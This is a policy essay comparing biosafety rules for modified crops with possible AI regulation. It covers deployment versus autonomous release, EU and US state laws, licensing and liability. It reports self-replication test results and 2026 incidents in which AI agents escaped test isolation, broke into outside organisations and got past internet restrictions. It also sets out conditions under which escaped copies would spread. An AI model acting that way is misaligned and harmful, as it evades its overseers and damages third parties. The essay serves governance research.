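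Both reports put new biodiversity funding at about $2 billion. According to allAfrica, $560 million of this falls under the Global Environment Facility's latest replenishment. Biosafety is only one possible use of the money, so a ministry official who wants to train customs officers to check maize may have to compete for it with a colleague who wants to pay park rangers.

The Parties' reviews will not show how light the procedure for grain is in practice. The indicators that the Convention on Biological Diversity lists for the fifth review include the share of Parties with document requirements for commodity LMOs and the share with qualified staff. None of the indicators measures how long a Party takes to approve an import, or how many modified crops arrive in countries that have never assessed them.

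## What would count as market deployment and as autonomous release of an AI system

The Protocol sorts modified organisms by their intended use, so a cargo of feed is treated differently from seed for sowing. A similar split for AI would distinguish market deployment, the nearest equivalent to the feed, from autonomous release, the nearest equivalent to the seed. Market deployment means offering an AI system to many users as a product that its provider runs and can withdraw. Autonomous release means making a system available in a way that lets it act, persist or copy itself without a person starting each step. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not use this pair of terms.

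### Weights and agents

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer adjusts them during training until the model turns its input, such as a question, into useful output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

An AI model is easy to copy but harder to run. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each would fill 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection could carry in about 27 minutes. To run the model, the weights normally have to fit into the memory of specialised chips, and this model would need at least three chips with 80 gigabytes each. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, although cloud companies rent them by the hour. A copied model does nothing until it has a computer and something starts it, whereas a maize kernel needs little more than soil and water to grow.

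A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. In an agent, software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes another, perhaps hundreds of times before a person checks the work. According to the European Commission, "AI agent" has no legal definition, but people broadly agree that an agent must process input from its environment and take actions that may affect it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) classifies an agent as a system rather than a model. The same model can run both a chatbot and an agent, so an official who examined only the model would not know which one the public was getting.

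### Four questions about a system

1. **Who holds the weights?** If only the provider has them, every use passes through computers it controls. Once other people have the file, they can run the model without the provider's knowledge.
2. **Who starts each action?** A person may start every step, or may set a goal and leave the system to work towards it.
3. **Can the system obtain computing power, accounts or money?** A system that can rent a server or open an account may be able to keep running after its task ends.
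4. **Can anyone withdraw it?** The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which returns, disables or takes out of service a system that customers already have.

These questions are closer to the capacity test for organisms than to the test of intended use, because the answers depend on how someone has set the system up. A system can be both a market deployment and an autonomous release, or neither.

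| System | Weights | Who starts each action | Computing power, accounts, money | Withdrawal | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot with a billion users | Provider | The user, with each message | None | Provider can switch it off | Market deployment |
| Hosted agent with internet access | Provider | The user sets a task and the agent takes the steps | Whatever users and websites let it have | Provider can stop it, but not undo its actions | Both |
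| Agent on a customer's own machines | Provider or customer | The customer sets a task or a timetable | Whatever the customer's systems allow | Provider, if it hosts the model; otherwise the customer | Both, or autonomous release alone |
| Downloadable open-weight model | Anyone | Whoever runs it decides | None until somebody connects it | Nobody can withdraw every copy | Neither, until somebody makes it an agent |
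| Agent in internal testing | Developer | Staff or a test program start it, and the agent takes the steps | Supposed to be limited | Developer, if it notices a problem | Neither, since nobody has made it available |

#### The hosted chatbot and the hosted agent

The chatbot is the clearest market deployment, but that does not make it safe. As with kernels in a ship, a tiny rate can add up to a large number. If each of a billion users had one conversation a day, and one conversation in a million led to serious harm, there would be 1,000 serious cases a day. The provider can at least change the product for everyone at once, but it may be reluctant to because users get attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and, after complaints, restored it for paying users within days.

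A hosted agent that books a train ticket meets the definition of autonomous release because nobody approves each click. It is also a product that its provider runs and can shut down, but the emails it has sent and the orders it has placed remain. How much this matters depends mostly on the third question. An agent that can only read web pages is not very different from the chatbot, while one with a company credit card and permission to rent servers could start a process that outlasts the session.

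#### The agent on the customer's machines

Many coding agents run on a programmer's laptop but send every request to a model on the provider's servers, so the provider can cut them off. If the customer also holds the model's weights, only the customer can stop the agent. A rule based on where the software runs would treat these two arrangements alike, even though the provider can stop the agent only in the first.

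#### The open-weight model

A developer that publishes weights for download cannot get them back. It can partly withdraw the model by deleting its own copy of the file, but a recall would have to reach every downloaded copy. The published model does nothing by itself, and most people who download it may only want a private chatbot, but someone else can connect it to tools and leave it running. The developer is then much like an exporter of feed maize whose buyer plants it, except that the developer has made copies available to everyone.

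#### The agent in testing

An agent in internal testing resembles the modified mosquitoes that a laboratory imports for closed research. The developer does not intend a release, and under either definition there is none as long as the containment works.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured the abilities a system would need to spread by itself. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the Institute, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's weights out, running the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. It tests five models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

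The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest version of the task. The models could rent cloud servers and extract model weights protected by simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and other companies use, and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

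The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the average success rate on its self-replication tests at 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for models from 2025. It cautioned that in a real attempt a model would have to complete several such steps in a row without anyone noticing, which the models did not seem able to do.

Some arithmetic shows why success on separate tasks can be misleading. If a system had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four with probability

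0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or about one time in eight. Ten independent attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because the obstacle that stopped one copy, such as an identity check, would probably stop the others.

These laboratory tests measure whether a model can do a task when asked, not whether it would try unprompted. Defenders in the real world may also respond during an attempt. But the tests date from 2025, and models have improved considerably since, so the figures are better read as a minimum for what current systems can do.

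### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test would be scored.

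At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had misconfigured the tests. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

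These cases are good evidence that a system can act on other people's computers without anyone deciding to release it. They are weaker evidence of self-copying, since a system that breaks into a server must still install a working copy there and keep it running. They also came from tests and training, where developers may give agents harder goals and fewer safeguards than customers would get. The intrusions were still real, and Hugging Face had not consented to them.

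### What triggers duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches most duties to two events. "Placing on the market" means making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the provider's own use.

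The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer can place a model on the market through a download, a cloud service or an API, an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a hosted model. A hosted chatbot and a downloadable model therefore both fall under the AI Act, even though the provider can withdraw only the hosted one. EU law on modified organisms also uses the phrase "placing on the market". The phrase covers feed maize, and whether the maize counts as released is a separate question.

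The EU AI Act defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", so autonomy does not separate one kind of system from another. It matters more for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. A model normally enters this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can also designate one. The Act's criteria for designation include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Wide sale and autonomy therefore count towards the same set of duties.

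The European Commission's *Recital 110* also lists models "making copies of themselves" among the systemic risks. A provider of such a model should therefore consider this possibility, but the ability to self-copy is not enough to move a system into a separate procedure.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers that the existing definitions cover them, but calls its regulatory thinking preliminary. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission announced that from 2 August 2026 it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which people also use in agents.

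The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include uses that the provider does not intend but that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. The Protocol has no equivalent concept to cover a farmer who sows maize meant for feed. The Act is less strict than the Protocol on testing. A temporary trial outside the laboratory does not count as placing a system on the market if it meets certain conditions, whereas a small field trial of imported modified seed is a release and needs advance informed agreement.

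#### Internal use in the EU

It is unclear how far the EU AI Act applies to an agent that only its developer uses. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, also calls this an open question but argues that the Act mostly applies. One of the paper's arguments relies on the words "own use" in the Act's definition of putting a system into service. On this reading, a company that gives its engineers in Dublin an agent to write code has put a system into service.

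One objection is that only systems, not general-purpose models, can be "put into service". Apollo Research replies that developers rarely use a bare model internally, and that the model should count as placed on the market once they build it into a system. The Act does not apply to testing before such use, or to a system that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks the research exception is narrow and does not cover work aimed at a product.

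Recital 97 of the Act partly supports this. It excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A leading company's newest agent would probably run on such a model. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties, so a developer could still contest the point, particularly for an agent that never gets beyond testing.

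### What triggers duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines this as making the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Hosted chatbots, hosted agents and downloadable models all meet this definition.

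The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), its version of the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same definition. The governor signed the rewrite in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a template common to the three states, to which Illinois adds independent audits.

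Illinois and New York also have a trigger earlier than deployment. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from January 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement includes details such as the developer's identity, offices and owners. New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule in its section on disclosure by large frontier developers. These filing rules do not require anyone to approve the model.

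| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Placing on the market or putting into service | Making a model available to a third party | Same as California, plus a filing before a large developer may develop or operate a model | Same as New York |
| Does publishing weights count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does autonomy or self-copying trigger duties? | No, but autonomy can help put a model in the systemic-risk category | No, but evading control is part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
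| Internal use | Disputed; stronger case for models with systemic risk | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The state laws cover internal use more clearly than the EU's law does. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Illinois does not require the framework or annual audits until 2028.

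None of the three laws treats independent action alone as a trigger. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. A model that evades control but does little damage falls below the threshold.

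The rules on reporting incidents have the same gap. An internal agent might copy its weights to another company's server and run there for a week, at a cost of $2 million. Unauthorised removal of weights and loss of control each count as a "critical safety incident" only if they cause death or injury. The developer would have to report the episode if the agent had used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the agent had found an unsecured route out, there might be nothing to report. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to property, although lawyers could dispute whether $2 million is enough.

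The laws also place their duties on the company that trained the model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), firms that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. If a business downloads open weights, connects them to a bank account and leaves the agent running, it has carried out the autonomous release but has no duties under the RAISE Act for doing so. It may have some under the EU Act, which also regulates those who use AI systems professionally or build products on other companies' models.

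### Staged access at OpenAI

Companies sometimes create their own tiers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen some of the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

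Access to these tiers depends on who the user is and what the user wants to do. OpenAI hosts both versions, and a person may start every action in either, so the tiers do not separate market deployment from autonomous release. The arrangement is more like that of a seed company that sells most of its range to anyone but supplies one variety only to selected growers.

OpenAI came closer to a test of autonomy with the next model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. No law required it to do so, but in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

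A company can usually redraw tiers like these freely, but SB 53 limits this a little. Large developers must publish any generally applicable restrictions on a new model's use, follow their own published safety frameworks, and justify material changes to those frameworks within 30 days. The law may apply less firmly to the small group with full access, because if OpenAI gives them the model mainly for evaluation, it has not "deployed" that version.

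## The case for and against two procedures for AI

The exporting countries' argument for exempting grain adapts fairly easily to AI:

1. Some AI systems, once released, can act and spread without a person starting each step, and others cannot.
2. Harm that nobody can recall depends more on this difference than on the number of users.
3. Officials can judge the difference before a release, and it lasts afterwards.
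4. One heavy procedure for every release would overwhelm the reviewers.
5. Autonomous release should therefore need consent in advance, while market deployment should need only a notice and compliance with ordinary law, such as product liability.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that advance consent is worth the delay mainly when the harm cannot be undone. This assumption seems reasonable, because a court can make a company pay for a faulty product but cannot delete copies of a program from computers that nobody has identified.

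### Published comparisons with gene technology

Nobody appears to have published this argument with the Cartagena Protocol as its model. Writers on AI treaties have mostly used other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear safeguards feature prominently among them, alongside bodies such as the climate panel IPCC and the aviation agency ICAO. The campaign group ETC Group discusses AI and the Protocol together, but it asks whether AI-designed organisms will undermine biosafety rules, not how to regulate AI.

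The closest comparison is a national law, Australia's Gene Technology Act. Yusoff (2025) argues in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* that Australia should learn from the Act when writing a law on AI. The Act prohibits any "dealing" with a modified organism, such as making, breeding or supplying it, unless the dealing falls into a permitted category. Low-risk work in a certified laboratory gets a lighter procedure, and intentional release needs a licence. If somebody releases an organism approved only for low-risk laboratory work, the approval no longer applies and the release needs a new licence.

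Yusoff, however, writes about AI in health care and wants a central regulator to examine risks that the EU AI Act leaves to companies. A reader who agreed with him might accept strict rules for autonomous release but reject light ones for a medical chatbot. The parallels with maize elsewhere in the argument are analogies that no published study has tested.

### One model behind many systems

The first premise is vulnerable because the same model can run a chatbot that waits for messages or an agent that rents servers, much as the same kernel can be food or seed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this versatility makes a general-purpose model a poor target for regulation. One model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, and each use has its own risks. The uses share mainly technical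 features, such as the model's size, which is a poor guide to harm.

AI can be sorted into two categories if the rules classify systems instead of models. A chatbot and an agent with the same weights differ in the software around them, and an official can inspect that software. Feed maize and seed maize may differ only in what people plan to do with them, so the two categories are easier to tell apart for AI. But this works only when a company releases a complete system. When a developer publishes weights, whoever downloads them adds the software that makes the system a chatbot or an agent.

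Companies may also design around the definition, and Wang and colleagues compare this to what happened with modified crops. EU law targets crops altered with recombinant DNA techniques, and they write that seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting plants may be as risky or riskier. The example is slightly unfair to the EU, since breeders had used radiation for decades and legislators deliberately exempted it, but it shows how a rule that targets one technique can miss similar risks from others.

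A company could make its AI agent stop after every 500 actions and ask the user to press "continue". If 500 actions count as one step, a person would then be starting each step. The regulator would have to decide how much an agent may do between approvals and whether the person must understand what they are approving.

### Large harm without spreading

A chatbot can harm many people without copying itself. If it seriously harms 1,000 users a day and the provider needs ten days to notice and fix the fault, it will have harmed 10,000 people, and withdrawing it will not undo that harm. Some of the harms that Wang and colleagues list, including fraud with cloned voices and help with biological weapons, require no autonomy. Providers also cannot easily withdraw dangerous instructions once somebody has read them.

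The second premise is therefore false if it means that only autonomous systems cause irreversible harm. A weaker version is easier to defend, namely that a chatbot's provider can stop further harm by switching it off, but perhaps nobody can do that with a system that copies itself.

Whether this matters depends on how fast people remove the copies. Suppose that each copy of a runaway agent makes *b* new copies a week on average, and that defenders then delete a share *d* of all copies. Each week the number of copies is multiplied by

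(1 + *b*)(1 − *d*)

so the agent spreads only if *d* is less than *b* ÷ (1 + *b*). If each copy makes one more every week, defenders have to delete more than half of them to win. At 60%, the number shrinks by a fifth each week and the agent soon disappears. At 40%, it grows by a fifth each week, so one copy becomes about 38 after 20 weeks and the growth continues.

If defenders can easily stay above that line, an escaped agent is an expensive nuisance and the popular chatbot is probably the greater danger. Otherwise, the agent's small number of users at the start hardly matters. The UK AI Security Institute's tests from 2025 are too old to show whether defenders can do this, and nobody has measured *d* in a real outbreak.

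A supporter of two procedures should probably also concede that some mass-market models, such as one that gives expert help with pathogens, need strict review for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Article 11 similarly allows countries to review grain strictly.

### Tools that users add later

Without asking the provider, a customer can turn a hosted chatbot into an agent by using a short program that runs the commands in the chatbot's replies. The chatbot has not changed since its release, but the combination can act for hours on its own. An official who reviewed the chatbot before release would not have reviewed this combination.

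Wang and colleagues also argue that tests of a general-purpose model before customers adapt it are a weak basis for predicting harm. Customers often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, or give it new instructions, and its behaviour can change unpredictably. For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

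A product's risk category can also change with how it is marketed or used. Yusoff gives the example of an app that estimates fertility from body temperature. Its category under EU rules can depend on whether the company offers it for conception or contraception, even if the calculation is the same. He also describes note-taking software for doctors that counts as minimal risk until clinicians start to rely on its notes for decisions.

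This objection can be answered fairly well for hosted systems, because every request passes through the provider's computers and the provider can look for long automated sequences and cut them off. The law can also put a new duty on whoever changes the system. Wang and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act already treats a business as a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. Australia similarly requires a new licence when somebody releases a laboratory organism. The Protocol has no such duty, so an AI rule could improve on it.

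The reply is much weaker for models with published weights. A regulator can find a bank that connects an open model to its payment system, but is unlikely to find someone who does the same on a rented server under a false name. Publication may be the last point at which anyone can ask questions and get answers. If so, a rule that applies only once somebody adds tools has the same weakness as Article 11.

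### Harm before any release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests. A procedure that begins with a release would not have applied to either case. This is an objection to the whole design, because these incidents are some of the best evidence that autonomous systems are dangerous.

The most natural answer is a third procedure for contained work. Yusoff describes how Australia does this for gene technology. Laboratories must do low-risk work in a certified facility and meet set conditions. Accredited organisations have a biosafety committee with at least one outside member. The committee reports every year to the national regulator, which can carry out spot checks.

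An AI developer could similarly need a certified environment before it tests agents on hacking tasks. Certification would not guarantee containment, since the developers in both cases already believed their tests were isolated or harmless, but it would have given someone outside the company the job of checking.

The Australian law also has a licence for people who acquire a modified organism by accident, for example through an unauthorised import. It lasts up to 12 months and lets them handle or destroy the organism. A hosting company that found a copied agent on its servers might need something similar if the law banned it from holding such agents, because investigators would want it to preserve the evidence before deleting anything.

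### How many releases reviewers could handle

Australia's regulator writes a risk assessment and management plan of 40 to 80 pages before it licenses a release. If an AI regulator had 20 reviewers and each needed three months to write a comparable document, they could finish 80 a year. If companies launched 2,000 AI products a year and every one needed this review, the regulator could review only 4% of them, and the backlog would keep growing.

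Splitting the queue solves this only if no more than 4% of products count as autonomous. That might have been true when most products were chatbots, but the definition also covers agents that book train tickets and most coding agents, so the strict procedure would fill up with trivial cases. A narrower trigger, such as the ability to rent servers or open accounts, would send fewer products through the strict procedure, but it would miss some agents that do damage in other ways.

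A critic could also attack the fourth premise from the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues note that a small number of companies develop the large models that everyone else relies on. If ten developers each released three such models a year, the same 20 reviewers could examine all 30 with time to spare. The premise is therefore convincing for products but doubtful for models.

Another way to avoid the queue is to have no general procedure. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank AEI, favours rules for specific applications over a single regime. A medicines agency would then look at medical AI and a banking regulator at AI for loans. People who know each field would do the work, but it is unclear which regulator would be responsible for an agent that copies itself between servers, since self-copying is not an application in any sector.

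### Consent when nothing passes through a port

Advance informed agreement works because seed has to cross a border, where officials can stop it. An AI model reaches a new country when somebody there opens a web page or downloads a file. Wang and colleagues note that developers can easily move models between jurisdictions, and they cite research arguing that companies are likely to exploit the geographical limits of the EU AI Act to serve European customers while avoiding its duties.

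This is less of a problem for a hosted product than it seems. The provider usually needs paying customers, so a government can fine it or block its payments. Under export law, a state can also require consent for a transfer that no customs officer sees. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, even an informal conversation with a foreign national about weaponising anthrax could count as an export that needs government authorisation.

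However, the same American rules exclude "published" information. If a government applied that approach to AI weights, a developer would need permission to send them privately to one foreign customer, but not to put them online for everyone. The exclusion makes sense for scientific papers, where openness has large benefits, but a system that might spread by itself is riskier to publish than to send to one customer.

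Hardware is another point of control, since AI chips pass through customs. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes that countries agree on limits to the computing power used for AI, with an agency that could lower the limits as algorithms improve or raise them if it judged that safe. These limits would restrict very large systems but do little about a smaller agent that can run on three or four chips.

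Consent by the importing country is the core of the Protocol's strict procedure, and it is the part that transfers least well to AI. A developer in Brazil might release an agent that reaches computers in Kenya although nobody sent it there, much as gene-drive mosquitoes can fly across a border. Kenya would have received no shipment, and so no request for its consent. Brazil would be better placed to refuse the release, but it would be deciding for every other country as well.

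### One model under five designs

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. In a test, the model copies itself to a rented server in 8 of 20 attempts. The developer wants to sell a hosted chatbot, then a hosted agent that can work for days and rent its own servers, and a year later publish the weights. All the designs below except the last adapt the tests for modified organisms and are not published proposals.

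If officials sort by declared use, the developer describes the chatbot as a tool for conversation and files a notice. The agent needs consent because the developer says it is meant to act by itself. The developer then publishes the weights "for research" with only a notice, even though some of the people who download them will build agents. This design takes the least work to run and is the closest to Article 7 of the Protocol, but it also depends most on the developer's honesty and foresight.

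If the rules sort systems by capability, the copying test determines which ones need consent. Suppose the law requires consent for any system whose model succeeds on that test more than a quarter of the time. The model scored 40%, so the agent and the weights need consent, but so does the chatbot, which has no tools and cannot copy anything. Similarly, a test of whether maize can grow would require consent even for grain shipped as food. The score is also uncertain. With only 20 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 22% to 61%, which includes the legal limit. The developer could reasonably demand more runs, and a regulator could reply that the model might do better with other instructions.

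Sorting by **permissions actually granted** depends on what the system is allowed to do once it is running. The chatbot has no permissions outside the conversation, so it needs only a notice. The agent may rent servers, so it needs consent. If the developer removes that permission and has a person approve every rental, the agent moves to the light procedure, which gives the developer a reason to limit it. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify because the developer grants no permissions itself. The law could treat publication as granting every permission, because anyone who downloads the weights can do so.

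The obvious weakness of this design is that agents may get access that nobody granted. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though they were not supposed to, so a list of their permissions would have understated the risk.

A fourth design uses technical limits as an equivalent of milling, which leaves maize unfit for sowing. The provider could skip the consent procedure by showing that its servers block automated use, end each session after a short time and pass no instructions to other software. The chatbot might qualify, but the agent could do so only if the provider removed most of what makes it useful.

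The comparison with milling is imperfect because nobody can turn flour back into a kernel, but people can undo many technical limits on AI models. A determined customer can also make an automated program look like ordinary typing. Published weights are even harder to control, because anyone who holds them can remove restrictions by further training. There is no known way to reliably make restrictions on an open model permanent while keeping it useful.

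Wang and colleagues discuss a similar kind of rule in another context, a requirement that image generators include filters against sexual images of real people. They say that such filters have not been totally successful so far. They would accept rules that target the technology itself only if three conditions hold:

- rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
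- the benefits outweigh the harms.

Limits on self-copying may meet the first condition, since a fine does little against an agent with no known operator. The case that they meet the second is stronger than it was in 2025, because real agents have since broken into other people's systems, although none of those incidents is a confirmed case of a model spreading itself. Whether they meet the third depends on how much useful work they would prevent. People who otherwise oppose regulating models could therefore support a narrow rule against self-copying without contradicting themselves.

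The fifth design has **one procedure triggered by a threshold**. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in California's law, the developer of a model above it would need a licence before offering the model in any form. The licence could set different conditions for the chatbot, the agent and the weights. It could also cover training and internal tests, which the other designs don't cover without an added rule for contained work.

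A computing threshold also has gaps. If the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the large one, using a tenth of the threshold amount of computing, the smaller model needs no licence even if it can copy itself almost as well. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that computing thresholds can miss harmful systems that need few resources, such as misinformation bots, and catch harmless ones, such as climate models.

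| Design | Hosted chatbot | Agent that rents servers | Published weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use | Notice | Consent | Notice | Depends on what the developer says and foresees |
| Capability | Consent | Consent | Consent | Treats the chatbot like the agent |
| Permissions granted | Notice | Consent | Consent, if publication counts as granting everything | Misses access that nobody granted |
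| Technical limits | Notice, if the limits hold | Consent, unless the provider removes its independence | Consent, since limits are removable | People can undo the limits |
| One threshold | Covered by the model's licence | Covered by the model's licence | Covered by the model's licence | Misses capable models below the threshold |

In this example, a test based on permissions separates the chatbot from the agent better than the other tests do, and it doesn't rely on a promise. It would still need one special rule for published weights and another for testing, so the scheme would no longer be a simple split in two.

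### Red lines, licences and liability

Published proposals mostly resemble the single threshold or go further and ban something outright. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) collects several statements in favour of the best-known ban, on self-replication. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, would prohibit even attempts at it, because a system that can copy itself to other machines can escape when people try to shut it down. A consensus statement that AI scientists signed in Beijing in 2024 is slightly more permissive, because it would let a system copy or improve itself, but only with explicit human approval and assistance, which is a form of prior consent.

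The same paper defines self-replication as creating, without human help, a separate running copy with the same functionality as the original. This definition is precise enough to test, but narrow. An agent that installed a smaller, weaker model on a stolen server, or tricked an employee into starting the copy, would arguably fall outside it.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over red lines. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw practical problems. One participant thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract risk behind it. "Autonomous self-improvement", for instance, is hard to measure because even improving a compiler, the program that translates code for a computer,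 might count. Another feared that an early red line would handicap beneficial work.

The choice is between a fixed rule and a reviewer. A reviewer can see that an agent copying its own settings to a backup server is harmless, while a fixed rule may not allow for that exception. But a company trying to meet a launch date can also sway a reviewer. Self-copying suits a fixed rule better than self-improvement does, because it is usually possible to establish afterwards whether a second copy was running.

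Licensing proposals give reviewers more discretion. The campaign group ControlAI wants a licensing regulator to enforce prohibitions on AI systems that lack a convincing safety case, that escape their designated environment, or that improve or develop other AI systems. The rule on escape also applies to authorised access that the regulator considers unsafe. This is stricter than sorting by permissions, because a customer could not make a dangerous agent acceptable by giving it permission. Read literally, the third prohibition might cover a programmer who uses a coding assistant to improve a spam filter, so the regulator would have to interpret it sensibly.

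The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, supports tiered federal licensing in the United States. The tiers are based on capability and high-risk uses, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A very capable chatbot could therefore face more scrutiny than a simple agent that runs by itself, whereas supporters of two procedures would scrutinise the agent more.

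The usual objection to licensing is that many models are already freely available. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that AI models are not scarce like radio frequencies, which governments license because only so many stations can broadcast. Smaller open models are good enough for many purposes, so a licence for the largest would leave out most of what people use. This is a strong objection to licensing as a way to control AI in general, but a weaker one to licensing the next, more capable release, which could still be dangerous despite the models already in circulation. But open models will also improve, so a threshold that catches only the newest systems may delay access to new capabilities by a year or two at most.

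Treaty proposals face the same difficulty and try to address it by covering training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a single threshold of computing power above which development would face oversight and audits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban AI far beyond human ability and any work that materially advances towards it. Some less advanced AI could continue under international supervision, but only in countries that had joined.

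The draft agreement is meant to go further than the treaty on nuclear weapons. Its drafters argue that the treaty tries to contain weapons that already exist, whereas superintelligence must never appear anywhere. If they are right about the danger, prior consent is inadequate, because one careless government could approve a release that affects every other country. If they are wrong, the agreement would needlessly stop a lot of useful research. The two-procedure scheme assumes that the dangerous cases are serious enough to need permission, but not so serious that a single wrong approval would be fatal.

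*Keep the Future Human* also suggests a way to treat autonomous systems differently without requiring a permit. It would classify creating or operating an AI system that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. In American law, someone who carries on such an activity, such as storing explosives, generally has to pay for the resulting damage even if they took reasonable care.

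Liability of this kind does not create a queue of applications, and it gives a company a strong reason to keep a person in charge of an agent. But it works only to the extent that the company can pay. A start-up worth $50 million that causes $1 billion in damage will go bankrupt and leave 95% of the bill unpaid, unless the law also requires it to carry insurance.
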